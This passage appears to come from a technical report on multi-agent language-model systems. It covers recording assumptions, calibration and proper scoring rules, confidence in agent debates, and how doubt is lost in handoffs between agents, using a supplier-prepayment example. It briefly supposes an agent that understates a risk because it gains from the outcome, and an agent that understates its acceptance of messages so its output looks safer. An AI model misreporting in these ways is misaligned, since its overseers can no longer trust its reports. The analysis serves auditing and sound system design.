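Any one of these observations would make prepaying the better choice. The filing date matters most, since only 1.3% of suppliers that file on time fail. The assumption that the discount won't shrink doesn't belong on the list, because a smaller discount would strengthen the case for refusing. If the advice were to prepay, that assumption would belong on the list, so the agent has to redo the list when its recommendation changes.

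Checking assumptions one at a time can miss combinations that change the decision. For example, prepaying is still right after a warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 3. It stays right if the prior is really 6% or if the ratio is really 3.5, but not if both are true, because the chance of failure is then 18.3%.

The owner should be a person or a role in the organisation. Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and sanctioned, whereas an agent's approval makes no one responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility.

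The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), requires analysts across the US intelligence agencies to distinguish assumptions from the underlying intelligence. They must state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it bridges an important gap in the information. They must also explain what follows if the assumption is wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their judgement.

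According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those with unexplained statements of confidence. That estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress to require reviews of analytic work in 2004, and the first version of the rule, ICD 203, followed in 2007. The rule's existence shows that people can work this way under time pressure, but not that their judgements improve as a result.

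Software can enforce more than a directive can. Jain and colleagues propose a system that labels every premise as draft, contested, committed or rejected, and blocks a consequential action until all the premises it depends on are committed. A person can override the block, in which case the system logs the risk. The assistant would test a premise only if the answer could change the action and was worth the effort. Jain and colleagues have not tested this design experimentally.

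### Withdrawing conclusions when an assumption falls

A list of assumptions is of little use if nobody can tell which conclusions depend on them. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) solved this problem for an earlier generation of AI programs. A truth maintenance system (TMS) records each inference a program makes and what it was based on. De Kleer's version labels each result with the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

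Call the four assumptions in the table *A* (the prior), *B* (the late-filing rates), *C* (the filing date) and *D* (the cost of failure). The labels are then:

- "The supplier filed late" holds under {*C*}.
- "The chance of failure is 17.4%" holds under {*A*, *B*, *C*}.
- "Do not prepay" holds under {*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*}.

If the finance director obtains a bank guarantee, *D* no longer holds, and only the recommendation has to be withdrawn. The 17.4% figure is still valid, so the purchasing agent can reuse it with the new payoffs. If the filing date is wrong, all three results have to be withdrawn. A result can also have several labels. If the supplier's own letter confirms the late filing, the first result holds under either {*C*} or {*E*}, where *E* is the assumption that the letter is genuine. It then still holds if only one of those assumptions fails.

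Now suppose the research agent finds a stamped receipt showing that the accounts were on time, and *F* is the assumption that the receipt is genuine. *C* and *F* can't both be true, so the system records {*C*, *F*} as a "nogood" set and rejects any result that needs both. It doesn't have to choose between *C* and *F*. The purchasing agent can see that the chance of failure is 17.4% if the register is right and 1.3% if the receipt is, so it knows what to check next.

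De Kleer had used the same idea to find faults in electronic circuits. Each assumption was that a particular component worked, and a contradiction narrowed down which components were faulty. The labels also save computation. In a small puzzle of his, trying every combination took 24 demanding calculations and ordinary backtracking took 14, eight of which were avoidable. For agents, each avoided calculation might be a paid call to a model.

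The method works only on dependencies that someone has recorded, and an LLM's advice doesn't come with its dependencies labelled. It also treats each assumption as either true or false, with no degrees of confidence in between. Withdrawing a conclusion doesn't recover money already paid, so the system needs to notice quickly when an assumption fails. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time a system takes to recognise that earlier grounds no longer hold. An auditor could change a filing date in a test copy of the register and time how long the system keeps using the old 17.4% figure.

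### Extracting assumptions from a model's reasoning

Agents often mention assumptions in passing while they reason. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents Planner-Composer-Evaluator (PCE), a system that collects these assumptions. The paper tests PCE on simulated household tasks in which two agents each see only part of a home and every message takes time.

The Planner, a language model, proposes an action and writes out its reasoning. The Composer, another call to the model, picks out the uncertain statements and arranges them in a tree up to three levels deep. Each branching point is an assumption that may be true or false, such as "the cupcake is in the living room", and each path ends in an action. The Evaluator then scores every path:

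score = likelihood of the assumptions × gain if they hold − λ × cost of the action

Here λ is the weight on cost. Sending a message is one of the agent's possible actions, so it asks its partner only when the answer seems worth the delay.

With GPT-4o mini, PCE agents finished the tasks in one benchmark in 42.8 steps on average, against 46.8 for the best of four rival systems, and they sent 1.7 messages instead of 6.0. In a second benchmark, they delivered 87.5% of the target objects, against 81.3%. PCE also led with two other small models. But the Planner alone needed 46.7 steps in the first benchmark, so collecting and scoring assumptions cut the number of steps by about 8% but used 66% more tokens (the units of text a model processes). The size of the gain is uncertain because that benchmark has ten tasks and the models are weak by current standards.

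For disclosure, the quality of the extracted assumptions matters more than the number of steps. Human experts judged 80.6% of the assumptions valid, meaning that the reasoning supported them or that they were plausible guesses, not that they were true. The figure was 76.7% where the Planner's reasoning was vaguest. The Evaluator gave lower scores to paths containing an invalid assumption, averaging 2.51 versus 3.63 for the rest. Its likelihood ratings still differed from the experts' by 0.91 on a five-point scale, which is a large error for a number meant to guide action.

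PCE uses these assumptions to choose an agent's next step and doesn't attach them to messages. A similar method could draft the assumption list for a disclosure record, but with about one entry in five invalid, the draft would need checking.

### Unstated assumptions and the prior of a language model

Some assumptions never appear in the reasoning. In one of Seo and colleagues' cases, the Planner proposed sending an agent to a distant kitchen because kitchens usually contain food. The Composer added that the other agent might already have emptied the kitchen, which the Planner had not mentioned, and the system chose to deliver the item in hand.

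A second reader can find some assumptions that the first one missed. It will find fewer if it runs on the same model or relies on the same sources, since it may well make the same assumptions. Another approach is to change one fact and run the agent again. If the analyst agent's estimate jumps when only the supplier's country changes, the agent is relying on an unlisted assumption about countries. Each test covers only the facts that somebody thought to vary. Dykstra accepts that a register of unknowns is itself incomplete, and that naming some unknowns doesn't eliminate the rest.

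The prior may be the hardest assumption for a language model to report, because it isn't clear that the model has a stable one. Aumann's theorem assumes a single set of probabilities that exists before the evidence arrives. A language model produces a figure when prompted, and that figure may change with the wording or from one run to the next. If the model has already read the late accounts, they may also influence the "prior" it reports.

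The company can test for this by asking for the prior in a separate call before the agent sees any evidence, repeating the question in different words, and recording the spread of answers. It can also check the arithmetic. If an agent reports a prior of 5%, a likelihood ratio of 4 and a final probability of 30%, the numbers are inconsistent, because a ratio of 4 gives 30% only from a prior of 9.7%. The mismatch shows that the stated grounds are not the ones behind the estimate, though it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

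It is usually better for the company to supply the prior itself. All its agents then start from 5%, which gives them the common prior that Aumann's theorem requires, and the credit manager is responsible for the figure. The company should still check that the agents update on the evidence, since a weak model may just repeat the prior it was given, as one did in Shao and colleagues' puzzles.

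## Measuring and reporting uncertainty

The analyst agent can be unsure whether the supplier will fail and whether it has read the filing date correctly. The 17.4% chance of failure is a forecast. The agent's certainty about the date is confidence in an answer, the kind of uncertainty that most research on language models measures. A disclosure record needs to include both, because the forecast depends on the date being right.

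### Four ways to get a number

The method that requires the least computation is to have the agent state its confidence after its answer, for example "85% confident". This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the model generates that figure in the same way as the rest of its text. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that such figures tend to be high and round, and that a model may adjust them to suit whoever it is talking to.

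A developer can also read the model's token probabilities, which some providers reveal. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes. If it gives "late" 90% and "on time" 10%, its confidence in "late" is 90%. This works best for short answers with a fixed wording. Longer answers look less certain because more probabilities are multiplied together, a length bias that *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists as a weakness of the method. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses token probabilities as a stand-in for internal confidence but cautions against treating them as the model's true uncertainty.

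Sampling means putting the same question to the model several times and measuring how much the answers vary. Suppose the research agent states the filing date ten times in ten different wordings, and seven of them mean 3 November while three mean 3 October. A program that compares wordings sees ten different answers. A better program first groups answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other, and then computes the semantic entropy:

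*H* = −Σ *p*(*C*) log₂ *p*(*C*)

Here *p*(*C*) is the share of answers in group *C*. Shares of 0.7 and 0.3 give an entropy of 0.88 bits. Ten unrelated answers would give 3.32 bits, and complete agreement would give 0.

The last method is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. A probe takes little compute to run but requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples for training. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works for the actions of an agent in a long task.

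| Method | Access needed | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Text output | About one run |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the output tokens | One run |
| Sampling and grouping | Text output | One run per sample, plus the grouping |
| Probe | Internal activity | About one run, after training |

Sampling is easy to misuse for forecasts. An agent that believes the supplier has a 17.4% chance of failing should answer "no" every time someone asks whether the supplier will fail, so ten identical answers look like certainty. Asking the agent for the probability is better. Sampling also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

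Grouping is harder for actions than for answers. Lin and colleagues point out that different database queries may return the same result, and that identical requests to an outside service may return different results if something has changed in between.

### The Brier score

Once the company knows what happened, it can score a probability forecast. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

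Suppose an agent believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *q*)². Otherwise the score is *q*². The agent's expected score is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The agent can't change the first term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second term penalizes misreporting and is zero only if *q* = *p*, so an agent that cares only about its score should report exactly what it believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

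If the analyst agent believes the probability is 17.4% and reports 17.4%, its expected score is 0.144. If it reports 5% instead, it adds a penalty of 0.124² = 0.015, which raises its expected score to 0.159.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the company used the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of its square, the expected score would be *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*). For any *p* below one half, this is lowest at *q* = 0, so an agent that believed the risk was 17.4% would do best to report zero.

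The Brier score rewards honest reporting only on average. If the supplier performs, as it will about 83% of the time, the report of 5% scores 0.003 and the honest report scores 0.030, so the understated risk looks like the better forecast. The expected difference in average score reaches twice its standard error only after about 150 similar suppliers. The penalty for understating the risk is also small, and an agent that gains when the company prepays may accept it.

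A bad score also does not prove dishonesty, because an analyst agent that did not know about the late accounts would sincerely report 5% and have the same expected score of 0.159.

### Calibration without information

An analyst agent that reports a 5% risk for every supplier can be perfectly calibrated and still not distinguish risky suppliers from safe ones, so a company should use more than one measure to evaluate it.

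Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration directly. It sorts the reported probabilities into bands, finds the gap in each band between the average probability and how often the event happened, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each band. AUROC measures only ranking. For the suppliers, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failing supplier received a higher probability than a randomly chosen performing one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

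Here are three possible analyst agents, scored on the thousand suppliers from the first section:

| Reported chance of failure | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for all | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0475 |
| 17.4% if late, 1.3% if on time | 0 | 0.8 | 0.0429 |
| 60% if late, 30% if on time | 0.319 | 0.8 | 0.148 |

The third agent's reports contain as much information as the second's, but on the wrong scale, so relying on them would stop the company from prepaying anyone. This fault is easier to fix than the first agent's, because with enough past cases, the company can work out that "60%" from the third agent means 17.4%. Such a correction can't make the first agent's reports useful, because they give the purchasing agent only the average.

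The Brier score distinguishes the second agent because it is sensitive to both faults. But the second agent's score differs only slightly from the first's, because most of the score comes from the uncertainty that remains even with the best available evidence.

### How well calibrated models are

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that resembles the third agent. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 were left. The model's probabilities for these averaged 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%.

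The model's Brier score was 0.351. Reporting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and reporting 10.3%, the share of problems it settled, would have scored 0.093. Its probabilities still helped to rank the problems (AUROC 0.714). It settled four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because the model chose problems by its own estimates and so tended to select those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

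*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a test closer to the supplier example. Agents from six companies answered 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 98.5, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its answers with a confidence of at least 90 had an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right.

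Sánchez then added irrelevant documents, as in a real folder. Across the six agents, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence of 80 or more. But the grading had marked some correct answers wrong because of how the agent had written a date or an amount, and under a provisional regrading the share fell to about half.

Models differ just as much on general questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was newer than several that beat it. A company therefore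 has to test the model it uses, preferably on the kind of question it will ask.

Some of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this training and found that it made them more accurate but raised their expected calibration error (ECE) by 13 percentage points on average. The models also assigned higher confidence to an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. The average difference was 18 points when they were asked to state their confidence as a percentage.

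This suggests the simple precaution of asking for the confidence in a separate call that presents the answer as someone else's. Doing so reduced calibration error in the experiment. However, the models had to rate all four options of each question, three of which were wrong, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have looked like an improvement. The largest of these models has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so the precaution needs testing on newer ones.

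### When agents see each other's confidence

Most experiments on shared confidence use debates, in which agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) introduced ConfMAD, a system that adds a confidence score to each message. They paired GPT-4o-mini with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 and tested each pair on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of reasoning puzzles and the general knowledge test MMLU.

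When the debate included stated confidence that had first been recalibrated by the system, both pairs were 2.9 to 4.8 percentage points more accurate on all four tests than in the same debate without confidence. For example, the pair with Llama went from 78.3% to 83.1% on MMLU.

The comparison somewhat favors ConfMAD because, when the two agents still disagreed at the end, the debate without confidence picked an answer at random, while ConfMAD picked the more confident agent's answer. This difference can't explain all of the improvement, because the individual agents' final answers also improved. But Llama alone scored 82.0% on MMLU, so most of the gain there recovered accuracy that the debate without confidence had lost. On one of the mathematics sets, Phi-4 alone beat every version of the debate.

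Lin and Hooi also recalibrated the agents' confidence using Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past answers to convert confidence into a realistic success rate. For the pair with Llama on MMLU, this cut the ECE of stated confidence from 13.6 to 4.8 points, while accuracy rose only from 82.9% to 83.1%. In this case, seeing any confidence scores improved the agents' answers, while recalibrating the scores mainly helped whoever had to rely on the final number.

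Agents may also need to learn how to use the confidence that other agents state. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models (Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) first to state calibrated confidence and then to take account of other agents' confidence. Five copies of one model debated for five rounds on six question-answering benchmarks.

Their theory explains why confidence could help. In a simple model of debate, each agent treats every answer it sees as one vote and shifts its belief accordingly. If two of five agents are right, 40% of the votes are for the right answer, and on average further rounds don't change the agents' belief in it. Suppose votes are instead weighted by confidence. If the two correct agents report 9 out of 10 and the other three report 4, the right answer gets 18 of 30 points, or 60%. If the scores are reversed, it gets only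 8 of 35, or 23%. The debate therefore improves on average only if correct agents tend to be more confident.

Averaged over the six benchmarks, the trained agents' accuracy was 5.2 points higher than ordinary debate for Qwen and 4.2 points higher for Llama. However, ordinary debate was a weak baseline, since a simple majority vote without discussion beat it on most of the benchmarks. The trained agents beat the vote by only 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Some of the improvement came from general practice at choosing between answers. In a comparison that isolates the confidence training, with varied starting answers in both versions, the gain was 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

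The first stage of training, before any debate, improved calibration much more than accuracy. On a set of hard questions, Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.217 to 0.153 and its AUROC rose from 0.576 to 0.754, while its accuracy rose by about one point.

During the debate training, the agents stopped discussing one another's reasoning and just gave answers. Zhu and colleagues responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think". If a system was trained this way, an auditor can't take these phrases in its transcript as evidence that the agents weighed each other's reasons.

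Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio asked in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (June 2026) what confidence a pair of agents should report for their joint answer. They tested 30 pairs of open-weight models on college-level questions, yes-or-no reading questions, hate speech detection and identifying a text's stance on a topic, using two sets of texts for the last task.

If two agents agree, each is 80% sure, and their evidence is independent, their combined confidence should be 94%, by the rule used for the two separate reports in Bara's proof. But agents that have just read each other's arguments aren't independent, and the rule made the pairs overconfident. Elahi and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a factor fitted to past answers. The median factor was 0.65, which reduces the 94% to 86%. That factor would correspond to a correlation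 of about 0.54 in the discount formula for shared sources.

The correction lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.112 to 0.063 when the agents stated their confidence in words, and from 0.100 to 0.055 when token probabilities were used. It doesn't change which answer the pair chooses, so it improved only calibration. Accuracy changed little on most tasks. With stated confidence, the method scored between 0.9 points below and 3.4 points above the better single agent on a measure similar to accuracy.

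Elahi and colleagues also tested their own version of ConfMAD, and it did much worse than in the original study. When agents stated their confidence, it gained 4.4 points over the better single agent on the college-level questions but lost between 2.8 and 7.3 points on the other four tasks. Debate without confidence scored within one point of these results on every task. The new tasks were mostly more ambiguous than those in the original study, and the agents had only one exchange. It seems that showing agents a confidence score doesn't reliably make a debate more accurate, and that recalibrating the final confidence figure is safer.

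### When the confident agent is wrong

Picking the more confident agent's answer works only if that agent is usually right. Lin and Hooi counted how often the correct agent was the more confident one when GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed on MMLU and had different confidence scores. With recalibrated token probabilities, the share was 67% (263 of 394 cases) before the debate and 57% (100 of 174) after one round. With raw token probabilities, it fell from 61% before the debate to 27% (27 of 99) after one round. The debate with raw probabilities was 80.1% accurate, slightly worse than the 80.5% without any confidence scores.

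One likely reason for the fall is that the debate settles the easy disagreements first, which would leave many cases where the wrong agent is confident and won't change its answer. ConfMAD's instructions may add to the problem by telling agents to pay special attention to the scores as a sign of reliability.

A combined figure can make the error harder to spot. Suppose one agent has the right filing date with 60% confidence and another has the wrong date with 90%. Under the independence assumption, the fusion method picks the wrong date and reports a confidence of 86%. If the purchasing agent receives only that result, it cannot tell that the agents disagreed.

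Comparing different models makes this more likely, since an answer with a stated confidence of 95 from one model may be more likely to be right than one with 98 from another. In Sánchez's test with only the relevant documents, picking the answer with the higher confidence would usually have meant choosing GPT-5.6-sol over Fable 5, although Fable 5's high-confidence answers were more often right. Recalibrating each model separately would correct this. It would also give nearly all of GPT-5.6-sol's answers the same confidence, about 83%, because its stated confidence in that test did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

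An agent's confidence in an answer is also different from its willingness to keep that answer when challenged. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give higher confidence to its correct answers, yet was extremely prone to abandon an answer when flatly contradicted. In a debate, such an agent could give up a correct answer to a partner that merely insists it is wrong.

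Elahi and colleagues guard against this by keeping an agent's original answer unless the debate raises its confidence by more than a threshold set from past answers. The method worked much better with the combined confidence than alone. It can't help when a wrong argument makes the agent more confident, so the disclosure record should keep each agent's first answer and confidence alongside the final ones. An auditor can then find cases where an agent changed a correct answer, and the purchasing agent can see that the two filing dates conflicted and check the register.

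## Passing evidence and doubt on to the next agent

A research agent that attaches "99%" to its report may mean that it is 99% sure it read the supplier's filing date correctly. A purchasing agent could take the figure as the chance that the supplier delivers, and prepay expecting to gain 18,800 euros. But the supplier has a 17.4% chance of failing if its accounts were late and 1.3% if they were on time, so being 99% sure that they were late implies a 17.2% chance of failure. At that level, prepaying loses about 680 euros on average.

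### What has to travel with the figure

Xia and colleagues argue that a signal of uncertainty needs its context if the next user is to interpret it correctly. They write the full statement as

*u* = ⟨*s*, *o*, *d*, *r*, (*a*, *c*)⟩

- *s* is the signal, such as a number, a label or a warning.
- *o* is what the signal is about. This may be an output, a gap in the information needed for a decision, or the conditions under which the system operates.
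- *d* is the decision it serves. A signal can help to find likely errors, control the next step, adjust the system between runs, inform someone or support an audit.
- *r* is where it is available: inside the model, in the system's working records, in front of a person or in an audit file.
- *a* is the party whose uncertainty it expresses, and *c* is the party that acts on it.

In one use of their policy assistant, a staff member asks whether the travel budget policy allows a laptop purchase for a contractor. The system first uses the model's doubt about its draft answer to help decide whether to send it. If support for the answer remains weak, the staff member sees a warning that the policy's coverage of contractors "appears incomplete". The doubt is now about whether anyone could decide from these documents, rather than about the draft. After several such cases, an auditor may read that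 questions about contractors often need a human, which describes how the system operates.

Xia and colleagues propose this as a way to describe systems and don't test it, but it helps identify mistakes. The purchasing agent that misread "99%" got *o* wrong. If the analyst agent forwards the figure without naming the research agent, *a* is missing, and the purchasing agent may think two agents agree when only one has expressed confidence.

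### Numbers, prose, typed fields and internal states

An agent can pass on a doubt about the filing date in several forms. It can send a number, such as 70%, or a sentence saying that the scan is blurred and the month might be October. It can fill in a typed field, which is a required slot in a message that accepts only certain values, such as "read clearly", "partly legible" and "not found", so that a program can check it. It can also send part of its model's internal state, a long list of numbers that the model computed while writing its answer, if the receiving agent can read it.

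Shi and colleagues, who described confidence laundering, measured how much doubt survives in three of these carriers. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, searched the web to answer questions that each required several facts. It answered every question 20 times, and the question counted as uncertain if the answers differed widely in meaning. A second component then had to predict whether the question was uncertain from a single answer and whatever came with it:

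| Sent with the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| A score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| A description in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Internal states preserved the most information. Measured by AUROC, the description gave about two-thirds of their improvement over the bare answer, and the score gave about a fifth. The accuracy results are harder to interpret because about 79% of the questions met the paper's strict definition of uncertain. If the test used those labels, always predicting "uncertain" would have been more accurate than using the score.

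Shi and colleagues chose a small model because a stronger one might have had high confidence in most answers, leaving too few uncertain cases to study. The ranking may not hold for the models that companies use. The experiment tested whether the doubt was detectable, but not whether it helped a receiving agent make better decisions.

Internal states have practical drawbacks too. The sender's developer must give access to them, and the receiver must be built to read them, which rules out many combinations of commercial models. An auditor can't read them without another tool. A company whose agents run on models from several developers can realistically use only words and typed fields.

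### When several pages repeat one weak source

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) compared prose with typed fields for passing on a specific doubt, whether sources that agree are independent. It uses "laundering" to mean that a model calls a claim established when every page supporting it goes back to one weak source, which is a different error from the one Shi and colleagues describe.

Each of their 100 scenarios pairs a question about something invented with five web pages. In one, four pages give the melting point of "Karneth bronze" as 924 °C, and all four cite a hobbyist's blog that calls the figure "just a hunch". A good answer can report the figure but must not present it as well established. Ninety-six of the scenarios have a matched control in which independent primary records, such as a laboratory report, support the same claim, so a model that doubts everything fails the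 controls.

A separate test isolated the citation links. Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of page sets in one neutral style. The two sets in a pair differed only in two links, which made the claim rest on either one origin or two. The table gives the percentage of claims that each model called established:

| Model | Weak source | Sound control | Links only: one origin | Links only: two origins |
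|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |
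| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |

The five models at the bottom almost never laundered a claim in the main test and still accepted most sound claims. But only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers much when the links were the only difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, did too, with 18% and 99%. Haiku and Sonnet had apparently reacted to the weak source's admission that it was guessing. That would not protect the company in the supplier example, because a press release isn't labeled as a guess.

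In 79% of their laundered answers, the six worst models justified the mistake by citing agreement between sources. All twelve models could use a warning if they received one. When one of the pages carried an editor's note saying that the figure was unverified, none made more than four errors in 100. In a small pilot with 30 scenarios, GPT-4o-mini made no errors when every page kept the original caveat, but 23 when it received only the confident copies. Haiku's errors rose from none to five.

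### Where the judgement gets lost

A model may recognise a weak source and still not pass that judgement on. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the sources, it identified 97 of the 100 weak cases. They then had it write a short briefing and gave only that briefing to a second call of the same model, as in a handoff between agents. The second call described 76 of the 100 claims as established. When the briefing came with the model's own label in a typed field, the number fell to three, all of which GPT-4o had mislabelled.

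Four OpenAI models took this test. The last three columns show how many of the 100 weak claims the second call described as established:

| Model | Weak cases it labelled correctly | Own briefing | With its own label | With Opus's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, most errors came from the handoff. GPT-4o-mini usually failed to recognise the problem, so its own label helped much less.

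An agent given more detail still needs a verdict. Jiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini in 30 scenarios where it could still see the pages. It laundered 22 of the claims when it also received the full citation graph, six when it received a list of the original sources, and none when it received the verdict. An explicit graph can even increase errors. In a simpler exercise, GPT-4o had to identify who had first-hand knowledge in a chain of people passing on news. It made no mistakes when it read the chain as prose, but when it received the same chain as a list of links, it classed 29 of 60 second-hand reports as first-hand.

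With Opus's correct labels, the four models together laundered none of 400 weak claims and accepted all 384 sound ones. The labels were in JSON, a standard format for structured data, but a fixed English sentence with the same content worked equally well. When Opus wrote its own prose warning instead, the receivers accepted only 344 of the 384 sound claims, because the prose sometimes added caveats that went beyond the verdict. The important thing seems to be passing the verdict on without letting a model rephrase it.

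The receivers followed wrong labels as consistently as correct ones. When Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini supply the labels, it called 41 of the weak cases independent, and the four receivers followed the wrong label in 159 of 164 answers. A typed field therefore moves the risk to whichever agent fills it in, and a company should test that agent on sound sources as well as weak ones. Mistral-7B labelled all 100 weak cases correctly, but only because it called nearly every case weak, and it labelled just one of the 96 sound cases correctly.

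The labelling agent doesn't have to be expensive. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled every case correctly. But a model that labels reliably can still be unreliable when it writes the answers. One of the nine, o4-mini, laundered 32 of the 100 claims when it answered questions directly.

These percentages depend heavily on who wrote the scenarios. The five weaker commercial models had an average laundering rate of 67% on the main scenarios, but 31% on a smaller set written by o3 and 39% on one written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The commercial models still divided into the same two groups. The main scenarios are also simpler than real cases: they are all invented, each handoff carries a single claim, and every page shows what it cites, which real pages often don't. On 20 real cases of circular reporting, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 false or unsupported claims as established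 and Opus presented one, though Opus recognised some of the cases from its training.

The allowed labels also don't cover a single reliable source that others repeat. They cover only independent primary sources, a single unverified origin, circular reporting and "unknown". The supplier's late filing is one such uncovered case, because the credit bureau and the trade press both took the date from the public register. Jiao and colleagues closed this gap by adding the number of independent sources to the record they released.

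### Computing risk along a chain

Labels for each source don't tell the purchasing agent how errors build up over several handoffs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, give a formula for this that a system can apply while its agents are working. It assigns each output a risk, the probability that the output is wrong. (This is separate from the probability that the supplier fails.) An agent's output is wrong if the agent makes its own mistake or accepts a mistake from someone else:

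*r* = 1 − (1 − *u*) × (1 − α₁*r*₁) × (1 − α₂*r*₂) × …

Here *u* is the agent's own risk of error, *r*₁ is the risk that the first message it receives is wrong, and α₁ is the probability that the agent accepts that message if it is wrong. The formula multiplies the chances of avoiding each kind of error and subtracts the result from 1. Statisticians call this a noisy-OR.

Suppose a research agent gets filing dates wrong 10% of the time. The analyst agent has a 5% risk of its own and accepts a wrong date with probability 0.8. The risk of its report is then

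1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.10) = 12.6%

If the purchasing agent adds a 2% risk and accepts whatever it receives, the risk rises to 14.3%. But risk can also fall along a chain. If the analyst agent checks dates against the register and accepts only one wrong date in five, its report has a 6.9% risk, below the research agent's 10%.

The system can estimate *u* with any single-agent method. The acceptance rate α is harder to estimate, because nobody knows during the run which messages are wrong. PropUQ-MAS has the receiving agent report how far it accepted each message, so an agent that understates its acceptance makes its output look safer.

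The formula also assumes that errors are independent. With three research agents like the one above, the analyst agent's calculated risk is 26.0%, even if all three report the same date. If they all copied one register entry, the risk should be closer to the 12.6% for a single report. If they worked separately, their agreement should make the date more credible, but under this formula each extra message can only add risk.

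Liu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, medical and programming questions with four open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. It improved AUROC by 6.1% on average compared with the single-agent signals it builds on. It also improved a measure of how well the risks identify answers to reject by 47.6%, a large percentage partly because some of the starting values were close to zero. AUROC rose from 0.754 to 0.842 in one of the better cases, a chain of Qwen3-8B agents answering medical questions, but fell in a few others. Both measures depend only on the order of the risks, so a company would have to calibrate a figure like 14.3% before using it as a probability.

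### When the receiver corrects the sender

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues objected in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) that a noisy-OR can't fully represent an agent that corrects another's mistake. A low α can represent an agent that rejects wrong messages, but it only brings that agent's risk back down towards its own *u*, and a riskier sender can never lower the receiver's estimated risk.

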